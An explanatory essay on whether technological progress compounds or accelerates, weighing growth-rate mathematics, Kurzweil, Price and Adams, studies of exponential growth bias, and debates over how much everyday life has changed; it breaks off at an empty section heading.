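# Compounding and nonlinear progress in technology, and why later eras can change more than earlier ones

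## What the claim says and how growth is measured

Technology compounds when each improvement builds on the ones before it. If engineers make this year's computer chips 20% faster than last year's, and manage another 20% next year, the second gain applies to a faster chip and so adds more speed than the first. Many writers conclude from this arithmetic that later generations live through more technological change than earlier ones did, and that people who judge the future by the recent past will expect too little change.

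The conclusion has a weak, a middle, and a strong version. The weak version is only that the absolute steps get larger. The middle version is that the percentage rate of growth stays constant, which is enough to make the steps larger. The strong version is that the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The middle and strong versions both imply the weak one, but they contradict each other, so evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

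The middle version of the claim describes output per person in the richest countries since industrialisation fairly well, while the strong version describes the total output of the whole human economy since farming began. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that the growth of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. He also notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

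### Level, increment and growth rate

Suppose output per person is 100 and rises to 110, 121, 133.1 and 146.4 over the next four years. Each of these numbers is a *level*, the amount of something at a given time. The *increment* is the amount by which the level rises over a period, here 10, then 11, then 12.1, then 13.3. The *growth rate* is the increment as a percentage of the level at the start of the period, here 10% every year. The *doubling time* is the time the level takes to double at its current growth rate, here a little over seven years.

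Growth at a constant rate is *exponential*, even at a tenth of a percent a year, although in ordinary speech the word just means "very fast". Growth by equal increments is *linear*. In the series 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, each step adds 10, so the growth rate falls from 10% to under 8%.

In the first series, the increments get larger while the percentage growth rate stays steady, so it is correct to describe growth as either speeding up or steady. "Progress is accelerating" therefore means very little unless the speaker specifies what is rising.

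A *logarithmic scale* makes the growth rate visible because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, linear growth as a curve that flattens, and growth at a rising rate as a curve that bends upward. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to his paper, plots gross world product since 10,000 BCE on this scale and adds the best-fitting straight line to show how badly exponential growth describes the whole span. The early points are rough. The first multiplies an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

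### Henry Adams and the coal curve

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure the speed of history. He wrote that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". This measure combines the tonnage of coal with the power engines drew from each ton, and Adams reckoned that engines in 1900 drew three to four times as much as those of 1840. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, so on his figures the tonnage need only have risen 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Better engines accounted for the rest. The ten-year doubling is therefore defensible as a measure of technology, but it overstates the growth of coal mining.

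As a check, Adams looked at ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for every decade back to 1835, got 234 horsepower, and called the result accurate enough for his purposes, but he named no ship from 1835 for comparison. He had no statistics from before about 1820. He proposed a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and, for convenience, applied the same ratio back to 1400. His evidence therefore supports growth at a constant rate over sixty years of the nineteenth century, but he mostly assumed that doubling times shortened across the centuries.

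He then extended the curve to 2000. If progress continued at the rate since 1800, he expected every American alive that year to know how to control unlimited power and to see the nineteenth century as being as childlike as the fourth. Ten more doublings would have raised power to about a thousand times its 1900 level, which is enormous but not unlimited.

Five years later Adams went further. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, a 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1920), he proposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical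 phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. This is an extreme form of the strong version of the claim, with changes coming closer together as a final date approaches, and both of the dates Adams gave have passed.

Scholars dispute how seriously Adams meant any of it. The historian William Jordy, in a 1952 study that became standard, read him as an earnest amateur who got his physics wrong. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, replied that Adams knew the physics of his day well and used thermodynamics as a riddle to unsettle historians who believed in a predetermined course of events. Adams is good evidence that the idea is old, but it would be unwise to grade him as a forecaster.

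### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known modern statement of the claim comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contrasts two views of the future. People who hold the "intuitive linear" view assume that the recent pace of progress will continue, while those who hold the "historical exponential" view expect technology to multiply by a constant factor in each unit of time. Kurzweil thinks the linear view comes naturally because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and even sophisticated commentators extrapolate from the short piece they remember.

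Kurzweil's law rests on two feedback loops. In the first, people use the methods produced by one stage of progress to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In the second, a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which speed it up further. The result, he says, is "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He applies the law to biological evolution as well as to technology. He allows that any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, and he expects a new method to take over when it does.

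Kurzweil's "rate of progress" is closer to the amount added in each period than to a growth rate. His statement that it doubles every decade describes, by itself, plain exponential growth, because at a constant growth rate the amount added doubles whenever the level does. His estimate that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001 starts from that doubling. Only the further claim that the growth rate is also rising belongs to the strong version.

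His best evidence for that further claim is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, and got a curve that bent upward rather than a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (about 26% growth a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (about 41%), and every year by the time he wrote (100%). The acceleration in his data is real but gentle, since the formula he fitted implies a doubling time that falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one in 2000. For technology in general, he lists milestones from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. That is much weaker evidence, because whoever draws up such a list decides what counts as a milestone, and recent events are easier to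 remember.

In Kurzweil's own model, the acceleration comes from growing spending on computation. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building them, and that this knowledge accumulates at a pace proportional to computing power. Those two assumptions alone give a constant growth rate. He then adds spending, which he assumes grows exponentially and independently of the other two quantities. This makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, so the rate rises for as long as spending does. If spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

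### One equation for the three versions

A single equation can hold all these cases apart. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues introduced it in 1960 to describe world population, and Roodman writes it as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here *y* is the level, dy/dt is the speed at which it rises (the increment per unit of time, measured over a very short time), *s* is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the *growth exponent*. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, s·y^B, so each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and the yearly increment by 2^(1+B).

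| B | Kind of growth | Yearly increment when the level doubles | Growth rate when the level doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | linear | unchanged | halves |
| −0.5 | between linear and exponential | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 0 | exponential | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1 | hyperbolic | × 4 | × 2 |

At B = −1, the level has no effect on the increment, so a rich society adds as much each year as a poor one. Between −1 and 0, increments rise with the level but less than proportionally, so the growth rate falls. At 0, increments rise in proportion to the level, and the growth rate stays constant.

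When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with the level. Suppose B = 1 and growth starts at 2% a year. The first doubling takes 25 years (at a steady 2% it would take 35), the next takes 12.5, and the next 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total never passes 50 years, and the equation gives an infinite level in year 50. Mathematicians call such a curve *hyperbolic*. A smaller positive B only postpones the date. Von Foerster's group fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and jokingly predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. As Roodman notes, population growth in fact peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic fit must break down before its date, but the fit alone doesn't show when.

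Kurzweil's double exponential falls between B = 0 and B above 0, because its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, which in the long run grows more slowly than any positive power of the level. Roodman points out, about another model with this shape, that a double exponential can grow ever faster without reaching a singularity. Kurzweil himself says explicitly that growth rates remain finite throughout the "Singularity" he predicts, which is a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

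The weak version requires only that increments rise, which they do in this equation whenever B is above −1. Absolute progress can therefore speed up for generations while the growth rate falls. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, studied the neglected case of negative B with the same equation (their "damping coefficient" is B with the sign reversed) and fitted it to output per head in a sample of developed countries after the Second World War. Every fitted value of B was below zero, from −0.17 for Britain to −1.43 for Germany.

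On the British curve, growth starts at 2.3% a year in 1951 and falls to about 2.0% by the time income has doubled, yet the yearly increment grows by more than three quarters. Each decade therefore added more income than the one before, even though growth was slowing. On the German curve, growth drops from 12.4% to under 5% over one doubling and the increments shrink too, so even the weak version of the claim fails there. Groth and his colleagues add that the same data might instead show countries settling toward exponential growth, which their fit cannot rule out.

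### Transformative AI

The forecasts that depend most on these distinctions concern *transformative AI*. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to AI's effects on the world, whereas terms such as "artificial general intelligence" refer to what a system can do.

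That leaves borderline cases unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Some economists prefer a numerical threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require AI to increase the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual economic measure of technology) by at least three to five times the historical average. Under their definition, steady growth at the historical rate can never amount to transformative AI, however long it lasts, whereas under Karnofsky's, a long enough run of ever larger increments might.

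Forecasters argue about these curves because the date they give for transformative AI depends on which one they extend. If B is 0, every doubling takes the same time, but if B is above 0, each doubling is faster than the last, so the same number of doublings takes far fewer years. AI might also change the curve, since the growth models reviewed in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* imply that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically.

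## How a constant growth rate produces larger and larger steps

Suppose output per person starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, which is the case B = 0 in the equation above. It reaches 269 after 50 years, 724 after 100 and 1,950 after 150. The first half-century adds 169, the second adds 455 and the third adds 1,226. The third adds over seven times as much as the first, although the growth rate stays at 2%.

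Each of these increments is 2.69 times the one before, and 2.69 is also the factor by which the level grows in 50 years. The match holds for any growth rate and any period. Call the growth rate *g* (here 0.02), the length of the period *T* years, and today's level *y*. The level *T* years ago was y/(1+g)^T, so the two periods on either side of today add:

- last *T* years: y·[(1+g)^T − 1] / (1+g)^T
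- next *T* years: y·[(1+g)^T − 1]

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g will add (1+g)^T times as much over the next T years as it did over the last T years. This ratio depends only on the growth rate and the length of the period, not on the current level or the date. At 2% a year, the next decade adds 1.22 times as much as the last decade did, and the next century adds 7.24 times as much as the last century. A forecaster who expects the next ten years to add as much as the past ten will therefore underestimate the increase by only 18%, but the same assumption over a century underestimates it by 86%.

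American output per person comes close to this example. The research blog Nintil calculates that it has grown by an average of 1.76% a year since 1800 and 1.95% a year since 1870. At those rates, each half-century adds about 2.4 to 2.6 times as much as the one before.

These are averages, and a logarithmic chart makes them look steadier than they are. Nintil shows that a population whose growth rate has halved can still look like a nearly straight line on such a chart. A plain exponential also fits an artificial series that Nintil built from an exponential, random noise, a few humps and S-shaped rises, and a growth rate that goes up by a tenth in 1950. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate never changed.

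### Why the curve has no "knee"

An exponential curve looks the same from every date. At 2% a year the level doubles every 35 years, and each doubling adds as much as existed when it began. An observer in either 1850 or 1950 would therefore see a gentle slope behind them and a steep one ahead.

On ordinary axes, a curve with a constant growth rate looks almost flat at first, then seems to bend sharply at a "knee" and rise steeply. The position of the knee depends on where the chart stops. If the vertical axis is just tall enough for the final value, a curve growing 2% a year reaches a tenth of the chart's height 116 years before the right-hand edge. On a chart that ends in 2000, growth therefore seems to take off in the 1880s. If the same curve continues to 2100, the 1880s look flat and growth seems to take off in the 1980s.

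Kurzweil illustrates the effect with the number of computers connected to the Internet. It grew from 20,000 to 80,000 over two years in the 1980s, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and everyone noticed. The growth rate was the same both times, but the increment was a thousand times larger. Kurzweil's linear chart shows a sudden surge in the mid-1990s, while his logarithmic chart shows the earlier trend continuing. The public had a good reason to notice the later increase, since 60 million new connections affect far more people than 60,000. The Internet had become larger relative to the population, but its growth rate had not changed.

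The growth rate is the same in the "second half of the chessboard" as in the first. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) retells the legend in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. Kurzweil remarks that the first half of the board causes the ruler little difficulty, ending with about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth, and that the trouble comes in the second half. He adds that by 2001 computing had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable computers, which puts it just past halfway. The halfway point depends only on the size of the board. On a board of 100 squares it would come at square 50, but the ruler would run out of rice at the same square as before.

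Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, the year in which the fitted curve reaches infinity, and that year is the same however the curve is plotted. An observer can tell how far along the curve they are by measuring the growth rate.

### Price and the scientists alive now

The best-known statement of this property of exponential growth comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who wrote in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive. Merton and Garfield, in *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, note that people have quoted the line so often that new readers may think Price borrowed it. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he also wrote that a young scientist who looks back at the end of a normal life will find that 80 to 90% of all scientific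 work done by then took place during their lifetime.

Suppose the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 45 years after becoming one. The total doubles three times in those 45 years, so an eighth of all scientists to date started before then, and the other seven-eighths (87.5%) are still alive. The calculation gives the same result for any year. Price recognized that, under steady growth, most of the scientists who had ever lived by 1700 were alive in that year, and that the same was true in 1800. He therefore did not think constant growth could explain why science in his own day seemed to have gone from small to big.

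The growth was not perfectly steady. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases of scientific publications and estimated how fast the cumulative number of papers grew up to 2018. A single exponential gave a growth rate of 4.10% a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years, but a series of exponentials with different rates fitted the data much better. The last column below is calculated from the paper's rates and applies Price's reasoning to papers instead of people.

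| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of all papers to date that appeared in the period's last 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 72% |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | 91% |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 81% |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | 89% |

Price's 80 to 90% is therefore about right from the nineteenth century on and somewhat too high for 1800. The earliest figures are the least certain, because only one of the four databases goes back before 1800 and the researchers filled the gaps in the others with statistical estimates.

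The growth rate in the table rises and falls, and it peaks in the nineteenth century, which fits a roughly constant rate better than a rising one. An earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), counted the works that recent papers cite. One of its fits instead shows growth accelerating, from 0.28% a year until about 1753 to 3.1% until about 1928 and 9.35% until about 2002. But this method misses old works that nobody cites any more, so it probably understates the size of the early literature and overstates later growth. The same fit shows the literature shrinking by 26% a year after 2002, most likely because the newest papers had not had time to collect citations.

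Price did not expect the growth to last. Science had grown by five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in three centuries, and he argued that it could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and they would cost twice as much money as there was. The New York Review of Books, in its review of the book, reported that scientific workers were already about 2% of the labour force and that research took a similar share of national product. A hundredfold increase would push both shares past 100%. At one doubling every 15 years, that increase takes almost exactly a century, and Price placed "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. He expected science to follow an *S-curve*, a path that rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a limit. He speculated, in a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, that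 the levelling off had perhaps already begun.

It had not. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, call his prediction perhaps "the most stunningly incorrect forecast in the study of science". They put growth since 1980 at 8 to 9% a year, well above the 5.08% that Bornmann and colleagues found since 1952. Even at the lower rate, the cumulative number of papers grew about fifteenfold between 1963 and 2018. Price had ruled out a hundredfold increase in scientists and their funding, and fifteenfold is more than halfway there on a logarithmic scale. Baker and Powell credit the spread of universities. More than two-fifths of the world's 19- to 23-year-olds are now in higher education, and their fees help pay for the researchers who teach them, so the talent and money that Price expected to run out kept growing.

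Bornmann and colleagues also tested the S-curve and rejected it, but the test is less decisive than they suggest. Over the whole record, a single exponential fitted better than a single S-curve for all publications and for the life sciences, while the S-curve fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. The series of exponentials fitted much better than either in every case. However, one S-curve fitted to 350 years of data cannot reveal a slowdown that starts near the end. The better evidence against Price's timing is that one steady rate fits all the years since 1952.

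Price was right that scientific growth has a ceiling, though he was wrong about how soon science would reach it. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists in which Fanelli and Larivière found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individual scientists publish no more than they used to. If so, the extra papers came from extra scientists, whose number cannot grow faster than the population for ever. Paper counts also don't measure knowledge, since researchers can split one finding into several papers. Bornmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether more papers mean more usable knowledge.

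### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil gets his 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century by applying this kind of sum to technology as a whole, assuming its pace doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final pace, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years.

Kurzweil does not show this calculation, but another of his figures suggests that he counted this way. He claims a century of progress in the first 25 years. The same method gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and another 40 in the next five years at eight times the starting pace, which adds up to exactly 100.

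The method is generous, because it credits every decade with a speed that arrives only in its last moments. If the pace rises continuously, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress and the first hundred take 30 years to arrive. That correction is small beside the effect of the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in the pace of progress | Doubling time | Years of progress in a century, at the starting pace |
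|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly American output per person) | 35 years | 315 |
| 4.1% (scientific papers, whole record) | 17.3 years | 1,360 |
| 5.08% (scientific papers since 1952) | 14 years | 2,840 |
| 7.2% (Kurzweil) | 10 years | 14,800 |

All four rows describe exponential growth, and in each the next century brings more progress than the last. Raising the growth rate from 2% to 7.2% multiplies the next century's progress by 47. Whether that century brings three centuries' worth of progress or 148 therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and Kurzweil offers little direct evidence for that rate outside computing.

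The computer scientist Edward Felten disputed that growth rate in *How Much Progress?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He calculated from the 20,000-year figure that progress would have to grow 7% a year, doubling every ten years. At that rate, human progress between 1992 and 2002 would equal all the progress between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Felten concluded that no reasonable definition of progress allows this, and that Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong".

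The comparison slightly misrepresents Kurzweil's view, because it assumes that the rate of progress has doubled every ten years since the Stone Age, whereas he thinks progress used to accelerate more slowly. He estimates that the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as 25 years would at the pace of 2000. The 1990s can account for at most ten of those years, or two-fifths of the century's progress, which leaves at least fifteen for the previous nine decades. Even so, a share that large for one decade would be almost as surprising.

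More importantly, the equality that Felten finds absurd holds for every exponential. If something grows at 2% a year, the last 35 years add as much as all earlier history. At the growth rate since 1952, half of all the scientific papers published by 2018 had appeared since about 2004, and few people who work in universities find that surprising. Felten accepts that exponential progress is a reasonable assumption. His argument therefore counts only against the ten-year doubling, provided that "progress" means the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, as he takes it to. Computing power per dollar has doubled every ten years or faster. But Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years requires a broader quantity that doubles as fast, and his list of milestones cannot provide one because it has no units.

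### How people misjudge exponential growth

Felten admitted that the 20,000 years had sounded roughly plausible until he did the sum, and he guessed that people are not very good at thinking about exponentials. Psychologists had been testing that idea since the 1970s. In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed students at Penn State a made-up pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1970 to 1974, and asked them to predict the 1979 value by intuition. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the right answer is about 22,000.

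The students' predictions fell far short. According to a later paper by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, the students behaved as if they applied a constant growth factor that was much too small, with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who uses a fifth of the true exponent multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7 and predicts about 400 for 1979. Just adding the last step of 93 five times would give 613. As the paper's title indicates, longer series did not help.

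These studies do not settle whether people hold the "intuitive linear" view that Kurzweil attributes to them. Wagenaar's subjects seem to have expected exponential growth, but at too low a rate. But Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as linear.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) supports the second description. Lammers and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. The average estimates lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. The bias therefore also affects how people see the past, since the participants were recalling recent news rather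 than forecasting.

The 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances, an American household survey, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Respondents imagined buying $1,000 worth of furniture on credit, gave the total they would repay over twelve monthly instalments, and then gave the interest rate they thought those payments implied. The most common total was $1,200. Because the buyer pays off the debt during the year and owes only a little over half of it on average, $200 of interest is a rate of about 35%.

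Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* compared the two answers for each household. The totals implied an average rate of 57%, while the most common stated rate was 18%. Fewer than 1% of the answers matched, and more than 99% of the errors were underestimates. Some respondents simply divided the interest by the original loan, which gives 20% for the most common total. Even by that easier standard, 3,066 people guessed too low and 240 too high.

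In their 2009 article, Stango and Zinman report that households with a larger bias borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other characteristics. Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, found that these households also paid 3 to 4 percentage points more interest, but only to finance companies, and only after a 1981 reform had weakened enforcement of the law that makes lenders disclose their rates. However, the quiz is an indirect test. Respondents may have quoted the going rate on credit cards, and households that are bad at loan arithmetic may differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

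The error in a long-run forecast that extends this year's increment in a straight line depends on how fast the quantity grows. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, the straight-line forecast after ten years is 120, and the true figure is 122. After 50 years the forecast is 200 and the true figure is 269, so the forecast misses about 40% of the growth. The pollution index grew by 172% a year, far faster than any economy. Straight-line forecasts are therefore fairly accurate for income over ten years, but very inaccurate for anything that doubles every year or two.

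Drawing the curve on a logarithmic scale does not reliably fix the problem. In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw growth curves on a linear scale read values with about 90% accuracy, but around 40% of them made mistakes when comparing the curves' future growth. A logarithmic scale helped with that comparison but made the values harder to read. When participants extended a curve themselves, they predicted too little growth on the linear scale and too much on the logarithmic one.

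## When larger steps make life look more different

At 2% annual growth, the next century adds about seven times as much output per person as the last one did. Whether people will find life seven times as changed depends on how one measures change.

### Increments, ratios and thresholds

The claim that later generations see more change is based on measuring change in absolute increments, which get larger every period under constant growth. If change is measured in ratios instead, equal growth rates mean equal change in every era, and later eras change more only if the growth rate rises. Change can also be measured by counting thresholds, the points at which people become able to do something that was impossible before, such as the first powered flight or the first antibiotic. Thresholds are probably closest to what people mean when they say that life has changed, but the growth rate doesn't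 determine when they occur, and people disagree about which ones matter.

The history of lighting shows how the measures can give different results. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reproduces estimates by the economist William Nordhaus of how much light different lamps gave for each watt of power. An early town gas lamp gave 0.25 lumens (units of visible light) per watt, an 1883 electric filament bulb gave 2.6, and a 1990 one gave 14.2.

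| Measure | Gas lamp to 1883 bulb | 1883 bulb to 1990 bulb | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment, in lumens per watt | 2.4 | 11.6 | later period |
| Ratio | × 10.6 | × 5.4 | earlier period |
| Threshold: first electric light | crossed | already crossed | earlier period |

The last two results are easily reversed. A compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave 68.3 lumens per watt, so moving the end of the later period by two years raises its ratio to 26 and reverses the result in the second row. The third row's result also reverses if the threshold is electric light in ordinary homes, because the later period crossed it. The economist Robert Gordon (2016) reports in *The end of economic growth* that no American household had electric wiring in 1880 and that nearly every urban home had it by 1940.

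### Urban's time traveller

*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), by the blogger Tim Urban of Wait But Why, includes a popular thought experiment about how much progress it would take to shock someone to death. Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him cars, recorded music and phone calls to the other side of the country, and he guesses that the man might die. If the man then brought someone from 1500 to 1750, that visitor would be impressed but survive. To kill a visitor, the man from 1750 would have to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. To do the same, a hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to someone who had never seen fire or heard language.

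Urban calls the amount of progress that would shock a visitor from the past to death a "Die Progress Unit". He estimates that one unit took over 100,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, about 12,000 years in the farming era, and a couple of hundred years in the industrial era.

If these figures are right, the growth rate itself rose, which is the strong version of the claim. If each unit multiplies the level of progress by the same ratio, the growth rate rose about fiftyfold, because the unit that ended in 1750 took 13,750 years and the next took 265. If each unit instead adds the same amount, constant growth would also shorten the units, but by far too little. For example, if humanity had reached one unit by 12,000 BC, it reached two by 1750 and three by 2015. At a constant growth rate, going from one to two takes only 1.7 times as long as going from two to three, but by Urban's dates it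 took 52 times as long.

However, Urban made up the travellers' reactions, so the acceleration he finds follows from his own decisions about which travellers would die. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on one of his talks, describes the unit as tongue-in-cheek, though not entirely. The unit is also too coarse for comparing periods within a lifetime, because none of them contains enough change to kill a traveller.

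Urban nevertheless makes a claim about such periods, in a passage that the blog post *Kurzweilian Whiggery* quotes. In the film *Back to the Future*, a teenager travels from 1985 to 1955 and finds the televisions, prices and slang strange. Urban argues that a teenager from 2015 would be much more out of place in 1985, before personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. He concludes that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985 because the world of 1985 was already more advanced, so progress from there was faster. That explanation is Kurzweil's law, so the comparison can't also count as evidence for the law.

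The blog post replies that personal computers did exist in 1985, when its author was typing on a Macintosh. It then asks whether cars, television, household appliances, space exploration, weapons and cancer treatment changed more in the earlier period or the later one. At least for space exploration, there is a strong case for the earlier period, which runs from before the first satellite to the Space Shuttle. Paste's *Not That Far After All* used the same film and the same thirty years and concluded that not much had changed, despite Google and Twitter.

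### Kitchens, offices and a grandmother

In a mid-1990s essay, the economist Paul Krugman applied a similar test to American kitchens and concluded that the way Americans lived had changed far more between 1918 and 1957 than it had since. Another economist, Tyler Cowen, used the idea in Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* as evidence that innovation had slowed. Cowen reported that he cooked in a 1950s kitchen, used the microwave reluctantly and did not think his food suffered. He also cited Alexander Field, who found no truly revolutionary kitchen appliance in eight decades apart from the dishwasher, the garbage disposer and the microwave oven.

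Krugman went further back in a 2009 conversation with the novelist Charles Stross, which the blog post *Krugman and Stross* (2009) quotes. He said that a visitor from 1909 would be helpless in an 1859 kitchen, a visitor from the 1950s might just manage in a 1909 kitchen, and people today would know what to do in a 1950s kitchen. By this test, each half-century changed the kitchen less than the one before, the reverse of what even the weak version of the claim predicts.

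Others replied with examples from offices, cars and surgery. *The Office Test* (2011) points out that an office had a desk, a phone, a typewriter and slide rules in both 1918 and 1957, but by 2011 it had computers that did things nobody could have imagined in 1957. *Cowen on Innovation* (2011) describes an Oldsmobile that the author's father bought in 1959. It leaked oil, did not always start in cold weather, and had no seat belts until the dealer installed them. *Krugman and Stross* compares two gall bladder operations in the author's family. His grandfather spent about six weeks in bed after one in the 1950s, whereas the author had keyhole surgery to remove his gall bladder on a Friday in 1998 and was back at work on Monday.

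People disagree even about what kitchens contained in 1953. The journalist Megan McArdle listed blenders, stand mixers and electric drip coffee makers among the things they lacked. The blog Balloon Juice agreed about drip coffee makers, which arrived in the 1970s, but replied that electric vacuum coffee makers were already common. New equipment also doesn't always change how people spend their day. According to American Heritage, 70% of American homes had a vacuum cleaner by 1960, but the machine did not save housewives labour.

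In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compared his own lifetime with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, counted mainly computing and the birth-control pill as comparable changes in his own life. He concluded that he had seen less technological progress than his parents had, and that they had seen less than their own parents. The Money Illusion's *Review of The Great Stagnation* makes the same case with another grandmother, who lived from 1890 to 1969.

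Nordmann compared about 80 years of his grandmother's life with 52 of his own, which gave her more time to see change. His list of inventions also annoyed readers. One joked that the timeline printed with the article had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Another wrote that he had agreed with Nordmann until he tried to list what had changed since about 1957 and the list kept growing.

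Nordmann's best evidence is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during his grandmother's life. But this measure favours earlier periods, however fast medicine advances later, because the largest absolute gains in any quantity with a natural limit must come before it gets close to that limit. If 20 children in 100 died at the start of her life, 4 died at the end, and no later period can save more than those 4. Another 80% fall would save only about 3 in 100.

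Whether life seems to be changing faster or slower depends largely on which room an observer looks at. One kitchen is enough to refute the claim that every part of life changes more in each generation, but it cannot show whether change in life as a whole is speeding up or slowing down. Judging that requires deciding how much the kitchen counts relative to the office and the hospital. One option is to weight each part of life by spending. Gordon puts American spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology at about 7% of gross domestic product in 2014, so computers and phones would get little weight. But spending understates the importance of anything that has become cheap, and weighting by hours of use would make phones count for much more.

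These tests miss improvements that nobody would notice on walking in. Gwern's *My Ordinary Life* lists many small ways in which everyday goods have become better or cheaper since the 1990s. Preferring the present also shows only that living standards are higher now. In a 2011 discussion at Econlib, a reader asked whether Cowen could believe that growth had merely slowed and still choose to shop from a modern catalogue without contradicting himself. David Henderson, the economist arguing with Cowen, agreed that Cowen could.

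### American households since 1870

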